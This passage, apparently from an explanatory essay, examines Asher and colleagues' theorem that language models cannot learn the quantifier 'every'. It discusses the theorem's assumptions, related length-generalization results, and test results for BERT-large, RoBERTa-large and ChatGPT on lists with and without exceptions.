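The theorem relies on a particular definition of learning. A model has learned "every" if, after a finite amount of training, it gives every list that fits the word a probability above some threshold and every other list a probability below it. If each further object multiplies a list's probability by 0.9 and the threshold is 0.1, even a list of only blue objects falls below the threshold after 22 objects. A model whose probabilities keep shrinking like this cannot meet the definition.

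Asher and colleagues also prove the result by assuming instead that the model starts with no bias toward any hypothesis and learns only from its data. After training on lists of up to 100 objects, it would have no basis for favoring "all objects are blue" over "the first 100 objects are blue".

Neither assumption clearly holds for a model answering questions. A model's answer about a list is separate from the probability it assigns to the list as text. When someone asks "Is everything blue?", the model only has to score "yes" above "no", and the difference need not shrink as the list grows. No learner, human or machine, could generalize from short lists to long ones without some preference for simple patterns, which the other assumption excludes. Asher and colleagues call their assumptions mild but acknowledge that they do not know what would follow from different ones.

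No direct reply to the theorem seems to have appeared. The closest work makes different assumptions. For example, *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers trained on inputs of limited length can handle some tasks at any length. This is possible when a shorter input can simulate the model's internal behavior on a longer one. Checking a list for a single exception is plausibly one of these tasks.

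### "Every" in a short story

In a story with three animals, "every animal was white" means only that the first, the second and the third were white. Asher and colleagues accept that "every" reduces to such a series of statements in a finite setting, although they do not count this as understanding the word. They also conclude that each model has a maximum length beyond which it cannot learn "every" even for finite lists, but their proof does not give that length. CoQA's passages are short and may be far below it. The theorem is therefore a reason not to assume that success on short stories will carry over to texts of every length, but it does not predict failure in any particular deletion or negation test.

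The failures that Asher and colleagues observed occurred on texts much too short for the theorem to explain them. They fine-tuned BERT-large on CoQA and gave it ten stories about two objects, such as "The car is blue. The house is red." It was right about all five stories in which the objects had the same colour and wrong about all five in which they did not, as if it always answered "yes". RoBERTa-large was right about all nine lists with a single colour but only 4 of the 53 with an exception, and all 4 had fewer than five objects. A bias towards "yes" would explain these results better than a limit that applies to endless lists, and training might correct it. In *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022), transformers did very well when trained to judge whether sets of sentences with "every", "some", "no" and "not" were consistent, although they tended to pick up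 on how the researchers had generated the sentences.

One of Asher and colleagues' examples, which they call anecdotal, closely resembles a deletion test. In January 2023, they told ChatGPT about a shirt with pictures of blue bears, snails, guitars, rabbits and stars, and fifteen hearts whose colour they left out. When they asked whether everything on the shirt was blue, ChatGPT said yes.
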